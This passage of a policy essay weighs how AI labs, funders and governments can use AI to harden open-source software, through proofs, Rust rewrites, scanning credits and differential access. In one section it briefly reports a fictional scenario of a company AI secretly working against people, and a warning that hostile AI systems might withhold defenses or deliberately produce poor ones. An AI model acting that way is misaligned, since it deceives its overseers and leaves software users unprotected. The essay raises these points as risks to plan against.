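Labs already help such projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* provides model access and usage credits, while security engineers check and fix the flaws the models find. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the program covered 19 projects in its first week, and more than 30 had joined by late June. The program is an example of the extra effort the argument recommends, so it doesn't show that the market would secure open-source code without help. Anthropic has reported a large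 number of flaws that maintainers have not yet patched, which suggests that a lot of useful work remains.

The same public goods problem makes it hard to find a funder. Niplav's *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?* gives a median estimate of about $1.9 billion for finding and fixing most vulnerabilities in open-source software. A few very expensive scenarios raise the mean to about $140 billion. The 90% range, $31 million to $168 billion, is too wide to be much use for setting a budget. The estimate also leaves out human reviewers and uses model prices from early 2025.

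One commenter on Niplav's essay doubted that the project would be worth the money because open-source software was already "pretty hardened". Curl, for example, had only 23 recorded vulnerabilities in 2023 and 18 in 2024. AI has since found thousands of flaws in open-source software, so the argument is a poor one in general, though curl has held up fairly well.

A helpful project can go ahead even if nearly every funder wrongly turns it down. This is the reverse of the "unilateralist's curse" that Sandberg points to. When any one of many people can take a harmful step, the more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the step and take it.

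### A rewrite that arrives two years early

Suppose the libraries in IFP's proposal would all be in Rust by 2030 without a lab's help, and by 2028 with it. How much are those two years worth?

IFP estimates that securing 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. It assumes that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, that attackers exploit about 0.5% of flaws, and that each exploited flaw causes $4.8 million in damage. An average flaw therefore costs

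$3,000 + 0.5% × $4.8 million = $27,000

At that price, $2 billion corresponds to about 74,000 memory flaws, or 740 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ in Android was about 1,000 per million lines, so IFP's estimate implies a plausible number of flaws.

But the lab can't take credit for the whole $2 billion. Any flaw that would have stayed hidden until 2030 would have disappeared in the later rewrite anyway. The lab's contribution is to prevent losses from flaws that would otherwise have come to light in 2028 and 2029. If s is the share of flaws that would come to light in those two years, and u is the share of the resulting losses that the rewrite really prevents, the gain is

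$2 billion × s × u

u is less than 1 because some users install the new version late and some attackers find another way in. The table uses 50%.

The same effort could also make AI better at attacking. Suppose it brings forward the next improvement in attack skill by w weeks, and each of those weeks adds $50 million in losses across all software. The net value is then

$2 billion × s × u − $50 million × w

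| Situation | Flaws coming to light early (s) | Attack skill advanced by (w) | Gain | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet years | 10% | 0 weeks | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Busy years | 50% | 0 weeks | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
| Busy years, attackers helped | 50% | 4 weeks | $500 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| Quiet years, attackers helped | 10% | 4 weeks | $100 million | $200 million | −$100 million |
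| Busy years, attackers helped, but the rewrite would have come in 2029 anyway | 25% | 4 weeks | $250 million | $200 million | $50 million |

The values of s, u and w and the weekly $50 million are invented, so the table can show what the answer depends on but not whether a real project is worthwhile. In quiet years, advancing attack skill by more than two weeks wipes out the gain, while in busy years it takes more than ten weeks. The weekly harm would probably also be higher in busy years, which would narrow this difference.

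The last row shows why it matters what labs would do anyway. If the market would have delivered the rewrite in 2029, the lab's work brings it forward by only one year. The help to attackers stays the same, so most of the net value disappears.

Waiting would save money because models are getting cheaper. At Bun's 31 cents a line, model fees for 100 million lines would be $31 million. If prices for the same capability kept falling tenfold a year, the fees would be well under $1 million by 2030. Doing the work in 2028 would still be worthwhile in busy years, since the extra cost is small compared with $500 million. Niplav argues that defenders can't wait for cheaper models, because attackers will also be able to use automated searches.

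IFP's figures may also understate the damage. If attackers exploited 1.4% of flaws, the usual rate for recorded vulnerabilities, the average flaw would cost about $70,000, and every gain in the table would be 2.6 times as large. The $4.8 million figure is also the cost of an ordinary incident, whereas IFP estimates that Heartbleed alone caused billions of dollars in damage. A 10% chance of preventing one $2 billion attack is worth $200 million, twice the gain in the first row. Much of the value may therefore come from preventing rare disasters that nobody can forecast well.

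Forethought points out that even a small speed-up can change the order in which two capabilities arrive, an effect the formula leaves out. If maintainers replace a library a month before criminals get a model that can break the old version, users who install the new one promptly avoid the attacks. But if the replacement comes a month after criminals get the model, they may already have copied keys and data, and replacing the library won't undo the theft.

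### Would it speed up AI in general?

People who worry about rapid AI progress may object that better coders and provers will help labs build more powerful models sooner. Forethought's appendices say that some applications, such as negotiation tools, are so far from AI research that they hardly affect its speed. For applications that do affect it, Forethought recommends comparing the benefit of having them early with how much better prepared the world would be if AI progress came later.

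Proof writing and code translation belong in the second group, because a model that can work reliably on large programs can also help with AI research. But labs already want that ability for their own purposes, so a little extra training on defensive tasks probably wouldn't speed up AI research much.

The concern is even smaller when a lab runs an existing model on open-source libraries, because this uses computing power that could otherwise have gone into building the next model. But the work also produces proofs and tested translations that a lab could train on later, so it may still have some effect on AI progress.

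This also limits how much the lab helps attackers, since the model isn't gaining any new skill. If a lab does train for defense, proof writing and translation appear to be the easiest capabilities to develop without also teaching the model offensive skills.

Slowing dangerous work would avoid some of these problems, but Forethought thinks this is usually harder than speeding up protective work, because one developer can keep going after another stops, while anyone can start a protective project without permission. This supports labs doing defensive work now, but it doesn't justify governments giving up on restrictions.

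### Attackers who go around the code

Attackers don't need a memory flaw if they can steal a password or trick an employee. IFP accepts that many attacks work this way and expects attackers to shift their efforts as memory flaws disappear. Sandberg predicts that language models will make new kinds of scams possible, so AI may make these other routes easier at the same time.

Niplav also mentions hardware flaws. Spectre, for example, affects processors, and Rowhammer affects memory chips. Software fixes for such flaws can noticeably slow computers or may not exist.

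All of this lowers u in the worked example. If attackers can make up for most of what they lose and u falls from 50% to 20%, the gain in busy years drops from $500 million to $200 million, which is no more than the harm from advancing attack skill by four weeks.

Some of these other routes have defensive technologies of their own. Buterin's first essay includes login methods that use a physical device instead of a password, which is hard to remember and easy to steal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that protection can always replace catching the attacker. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because giving everybody body armor isn't feasible.

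### Would the money do more for basic security?

Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting devices that can't easily be updated behind strict firewalls and giving each part of a large system only the access it needs. They call these "bog-standard security ideas". Equifax needed something even simpler, a complete list of the software it was running. *Tipping the Scales* likewise lists stronger policies on ordinary cybersecurity as its first recommendation and research that favors defense as its second.

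When a hospital chooses how to spend its own budget, it should usually prioritize basic security. A verified library doesn't protect the hospital until someone installs it, but a firewall can protect an old scanner that will never receive the library.

Labs have capable models, computing power and people who know how to use them, but these can't produce an inventory of a hospital's computers without access and staff on site. Labs have the greatest advantage where one piece of work protects many users at once. ISRG thinks the most useful step is to make AI security audits cheap enough for the vast majority of developers, and labs are well placed to do this.

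The objection does apply to government grants and charitable donations, which could pay for rewrites or for installing patches. If organizations aren't installing the patches they already have, paying them to do so may prevent more harm than paying for another rewrite.

### When defensive work becomes an excuse

A lab could use its defensive projects to justify releasing a more dangerous model. It could also assume that somebody will build the necessary defenses in time. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged that assumption in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post. He asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, nobody had prepared for AI-induced delusions by building an AI that could talk people out of them.

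The evidence from software security is more mixed. Anthropic let selected defenders use Mythos Preview before releasing a similar model to everyone, so some defensive work came first, but the backlog of unpatched flaws kept growing.

Kokotajlo fears that a company could proudly fund many defensive projects while leaving out the ones that matter. He is discussing a fictional future in which the company's AI secretly works against people, but he compares this to how companies can respond to public concern about their power with token gestures. Outsiders would have trouble proving anything was wrong, because experts rarely agree on what a company ought to be doing.

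In reply, Tom Davidson suggested asking independent experts to list the 50 most promising projects and comparing their list with the AI's. Kokotajlo doubted that a mismatch would create enough pressure to change anything. The comparison would still be useful for cyber defense, because the important libraries are easier to identify than the best way to govern a company.

Another participant warned that AI systems working against people might withhold useful defenses or produce poor ones. Proofs offer some protection against poor defenses if people control the specification, but a hostile AI could still refuse to help. A commenter on Niplav's essay recommends that maintainers who distrust AI-written code help write the specification.

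Labs can also measure the protection that has reached users, so that they don't use defensive work as an excuse. A patch that maintainers haven't accepted, or a rewrite that nobody runs, shouldn't count in favor of releasing a model that can attack the old code.

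## What labs, funders and governments can do

Labs can do the most good by helping to secure shared code that nobody else pays to secure. Several programs now aim to do this, and most of them donate computing power or access to models. The people who check, accept and install the results are scarcer than either, and they get much less of the funding.

### Training tasks and benchmarks

A lab can train a model on a defensive task if software can score each attempt. A proof checker can score proofs. Scoring a translation requires tests that the model never sees, because Reboot's interpreters passed every test that guided them and then failed many new ones. Scoring a patch requires several exploits, so that blocking only one isn't enough to pass.

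Outsiders can publish such tasks for any lab to use. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends more benchmarks for writing specifications and proofs, but at least one existing benchmark may already be too easy. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarizes research, reports that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a verification benchmark. CLEVER's own scoring accepted 81.3%, so graders can disagree about whether a specification is right. A more useful benchmark would give an agent an old program, its bug reports and its mailing list, and test whether the agent can work out what the program is supposed to do.

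In *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an August 2026 LessWrong post, the formal-methods researcher who found soundness bugs in four verification tools proposes a competition in which one side hardens software and the other attacks it. It would have a public leaderboard to give AI labs a reason to take part. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is an encouraging precedent because its teams patched a much larger share of the planted flaws in the second year, although better models probably explain part of the gain.

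Labs could also run the missing experiment on whether training a model on proofs makes it better at hacking. Knowing the answer before they scale up such training would be worth two modest training runs.

### Donated computing and free proofs

In August 2026, Anthropic set up the Defender Advantage Fund, which gives $35 million in Claude credits to organizations that help open-source maintainers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the credits can be used to patch widely used projects, automate that work in ways other projects can copy, or make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. The third use could include proofs and memory-safe rewrites. The first two risk sending more patches to maintainers who already struggle to handle the ones they get.

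Anthropic's free scanning service has the same problem. Anthropic says it accepts established projects that many people depend on and usually turns away brand-new ones. Maintainers are still responsible for verifying both the reports and the fixes (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Free AI Security Scans for Open Source*).

Google subsidizes harnesses more directly. Under its *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules*, a contributor can earn up to $5,000 for first connecting a project to OSS-Fuzz, but only once the harnesses are in the project's own code and build system. An AI agent can write a harness for a few dollars, so the reward now mostly pays for the harder part, getting maintainers to accept it.

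Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the proofs about 123 libraries, offers free verification to open-source projects. This suits maintainers better than a stream of bug reports, because verifying existing code creates little work for them unless it exposes a flaw. In an earlier project, Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with machine-checked correctness. The work took about two person-days, versus an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. But the textbook already stated every theorem, and few libraries come with a similar list of statements to prove.

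Together, the Defender Advantage Fund and Project Glasswing offer up to $135 million in credits. Under Glasswing, Anthropic donated $4 million in cash to open-source security organizations. Credits are cheaper for a lab to give than cash, but a maintainer can't use them to take a day off from a regular job to review patches. OpenAI's Patch the Planet addresses this lack of time better by sending engineers along with the credits.

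### Giving defenders access first

Differential access means giving defenders a capable AI system earlier or on better terms than others get it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes three approaches. For low-risk capabilities, a developer can promote access, spreading them as widely as possible. For medium-risk capabilities, the developer can manage access by controlling distribution and favoring certain defenders. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer can deny access by default and make exceptions only for selected defenders.

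Proof writing and translation fit the first approach, finding flaws fits the second, and writing exploits for important systems fits the third. These tasks are hard to separate because one general model can do all of them, so the developer has to use classifiers, which are programs that block particular kinds of request.

In April 2026, Anthropic began by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists a price of $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes, once the free credits run out. One early find was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated tests had run five million times. The best evidence so far of the program's effect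 is Mosk's comparison, which shows much more disclosure but not yet fewer successful attacks.

Since August, some business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code without direct access to the model. They receive findings and suggested patches but can't ask for an exploit. This is sensible because customers benefit from the model's skills while its outputs are restricted. Anthropic still has to make sure customers scan only their own code, because a finding about somebody else's library would help an attacker.

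In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of more direct access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Confirming flaws, analyzing malware, responding to attacks | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks and exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
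| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized level, where the US government takes part in reviewing applications. Applicants at every level must verify their identity, and Anthropic normally keeps their data to look for misuse. Red Team applicants also need background checks and evidence of their work. For example, a small testing firm without a recognized credential must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Anyone can review code or patch known flaws without the program, so it matters more for finding and confirming new flaws than for ordinary repairs.

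OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives specially tuned models to vetted companies and independent security professionals, a broader group than Glasswing's first members. On April 30, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

### Who gets left out

In the IAPS memo *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appear to be less involved in these programs than technology companies. Anthropic's October levels partly address this, because infrastructure operators, maintainers and bug bounty hunters can now apply for Defense Access. But a hospital with nobody to run the model gains little from approval. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also object that the programs concentrate on finding flaws, while hospitals and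 utilities need help deciding what to do when they can't interrupt a system to patch it.

Cost excludes other defenders. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want programs to offer cheaper models too. CWE-bench supports their proposal, since its cheapest agent was not far behind the best at repairing flaws. Many defenders would benefit more from running a cheap model on all their software than from running the best model on a small part of it.

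Selective access also gives AI companies influence over competition between security firms, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports. A firm still waiting for approval has to compete with rivals that already have the better model.

Even approved defenders can suddenly lose access to AI models. On June 12, 2026, the White House ordered a ban on any foreign national using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by pausing both models for everyone, including its cybersecurity customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A library already verified or rewritten would have kept protecting its users during the pause.

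Early access gives defenders only a short head start. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. Defenders therefore benefit most if they use those months to make lasting repairs.

### The Great Refactor

The Institute for Progress wants a temporary nonprofit to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. The nonprofit would choose libraries that many programs depend on and that have few resources but good enough tests to check a translation. The budget is $98.15 million over five years.

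| Expense | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Staff of 43 | $69.9 million |
| Grants to maintainers | $10 million |
| Rent, travel and administration | $8.25 million |
| AI model fees | $5 million |
| Outside security testing and bug bounties | $5 million |

This comes to about $1 a line. DARPA's Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1,000 a line, which would bring the same project to $100 billion.

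Bun's rewrite provides a rough check on both figures. At $1,000 a line, it would have cost $535 million. Sumner thought that three developers could have done it by hand in about a year. IFP assumes that a Rust engineer costs $280,000 a year in salary and overheads, which would put the total at $840,000, or about $1.60 a line. Sumner may have been optimistic, but he would have to be off by a factor of several hundred for the industry estimate to be right. That estimate makes more sense if it covers much more than translation, such as retesting and recertifying military equipment.

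IFP's figure looks too low, though not by nearly as much. IFP budgets 5 cents a line for AI, while Bun's rewrite cost 31 cents. At Bun's rate, the whole project would cost about $124 million. Proving that the translations are equivalent to the original C would bring the total to about $147 million, at the 23 cents a line that Kim and colleagues paid for very short programs. Proofs about larger programs would probably cost more.

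Staff time is tighter, because fifteen Rust engineers would have to validate 100 million lines in five years, or about 5,300 lines each per working day. Nobody can read code carefully at that speed, so automated checks would have to do nearly all the validation. Still, at that rate one engineer would have almost four weeks for a program the size of libgit2's example, and a developer got that example's translation to pass two limited checks in eight hours.

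Adoption is the weakest part of the budget. A hundred million lines of code is about 1,800 libraries the size of zlib, so the grants average about $5,500 per library. IFP plans to give grants to only some projects and would hire five people to help users switch, but a maintainer who agrees to support a new codebase for years takes on far more than $5,500 worth of work.

The project apparently still had no such budget in 2026. daily.dev, summarizing an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, lists securing the $100 million among its remaining challenges. There may be money for it, since the OpenAI Foundation has plans to commit up to billions of dollars to resilience, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

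Known grants for similar work are much smaller. Craig Newmark Philanthropies gave ISRG $100,000 for 2026, a thousandth of what IFP wants. *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) credits Newmark's support with helping ISRG's memory-safety project get its software into use. The project's version of `sudo`, the command that runs other commands with administrator rights, has become a default. That is a good result for the money, although other funders may have contributed.

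Canonical, the publisher of Ubuntu, is funding a three-year PhD project at the University of Bristol on automatic translation from C to Rust. A British public research funder is matching the money, according to It's FOSS's *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026) explains that Canonical is funding the work because an enormous amount of mature C would be expensive and risky to rewrite by hand. The project aims to translate programs of several hundred thousand lines. General-purpose AI models may be able to do this before the student graduates, so the project's most lasting contribution would probably be better ways to check translations.

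A funder could start with twenty parsers the size of zlib, about a million lines in total, instead of committing to all 100 million. It could then pay for more only if Linux distributions started shipping the first ones.

### Paying for people and specifications

The LessWrong post argues against paying a few companies to have AI mass-produce verified replacements for popular software. An agent can't learn from the code alone everything that people meant the software to do. For example, the developers of Ubuntu's Rust tools missed precautions that were in the GNU versions, and a proof of memory safety would not have revealed the omissions.

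The author wants to harden every popular open-source project, but objects to replacing software without involving the people who understand it. That objection applies much less to proofs about existing code, which leave existing precautions in place.

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes to train people around the world, since banks and hospitals in Morocco or India will need protection too. Fellows would work on critical software in several countries and take their skills home. Software engineers could take an online course of two or three months, which would teach them to recognize proofs that establish nothing useful. Companies and cities could borrow verification engineers for their own systems. These engineers could work on software that credits for open-source projects can't reach, such as the programs that small banks and hospitals buy from vendors with little reason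 to improve them.

These plans need experienced leaders, and according to the post, hiring them quickly will be very hard. Funders could start by expanding existing programs. The Open Source Security Foundation will place newcomers with nine security projects for 12 weeks starting in January 2027, according to its *Apply Now* (2026). It also promotes a free course on finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI.

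The post also recommends funding libraries of reusable specifications. A precise description of Rust would be a good candidate, since Kim and colleagues had to work without compatible descriptions of C and Rust. The Rust Project's *Looking for funding* lists an executable specification of Rust, with no sponsor or price yet. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025), a DARPA-funded team is developing formal models of C and Rust for certified translation. A sponsor should therefore find out how much the two projects overlap.

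Another proposal is to pay bounties for soundness bugs in proof tools. Its author has an interest in the idea, having expressed a wish to run such a program, but the bugs would be easy to confirm. A researcher who breaks a proof assistant can submit an accepted proof that 0 = 1, which the tool's developers can check in seconds. This would spare them most of the doubtful reports that burden other maintainers. Attackers would learn little they could use directly, although a dishonest supplier could exploit an unfixed bug to pass off flawed software as verified.

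*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes two kinds of verification work that funders could support. The first is a risky attempt to make AI capable of verifying programs of more than a million lines. The second is to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, such as the database SQLite or the library behind curl, with a plan for getting people to use the result. AI labs already spend far more on the first than a charity could add, so the second is a better use of donations, particularly now that agents have made proofs of this size much cheaper than the essay predicted.

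### What governments can add

Labs and charities can't fix some software because only a government has the code. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt recommend that US agencies use AI to find and fix flaws in software that the government developed itself, and in any new code they write. The government controls both the code and many of the machines that run it, so it can avoid much of the delay that open-source patches face.

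They also want national laboratories, AI developers and infrastructure operators to build systems that recommend other protections when an operator can't patch. A hospital might learn, for example, which connections to an old scanner to block. This helps people who don't benefit from better patch writing, and it reveals much less to attackers than a published patch does.

Governments are also large customers, and IFP proposes that their purchasing rules favor memory-safe software. This would give suppliers a reason to switch to translated libraries and cost little public money up front, though suppliers may raise their prices. The rules should limit how much unsafe code remains, so that literal translations like c2rust's don't qualify.

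### Comparing the measures

The ratings in this table are judgments, except for the costs, which come from the programs' own figures.

| Measure | Time to first results | Known cost | Benefit to attackers | Dependence on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks and benchmarks | Months | No overall figure | Low for proofs, higher for patches | High, since better models protect nobody by themselves |
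| Credits for scanning and patching | Days to weeks | $35 million fund, plus up to $100 million for Glasswing | Moderate while fixes are waiting | High |
| Free proofs of existing code | Weeks | No overall figure | Low if failed proofs stay private | Low if the proof covers the code people run |
| Differential access | Days to months | Model fees, partly covered by credits | Low unless access leaks | High |
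| The Great Refactor | Years for the whole plan | $98 million, probably more | Very low | Very high |
| Training people | Months to years | No overall figure | Low | Moderate, since employers must use the skills |
| Reusable specifications and bounties | Months to years | No overall figure | Low | Moderate |

Access and scanning work fastest, so they make sense while defenders have a few months' lead. Proofs of existing code deserve more money than they get, because they require the least from maintainers and users. For measures that depend heavily on adoption, funders could hold back part of each payment, as Google does with its reward for harnesses. A rewrite team might receive half its money when the new library passes its checks and the rest when a major Linux distribution ships it.
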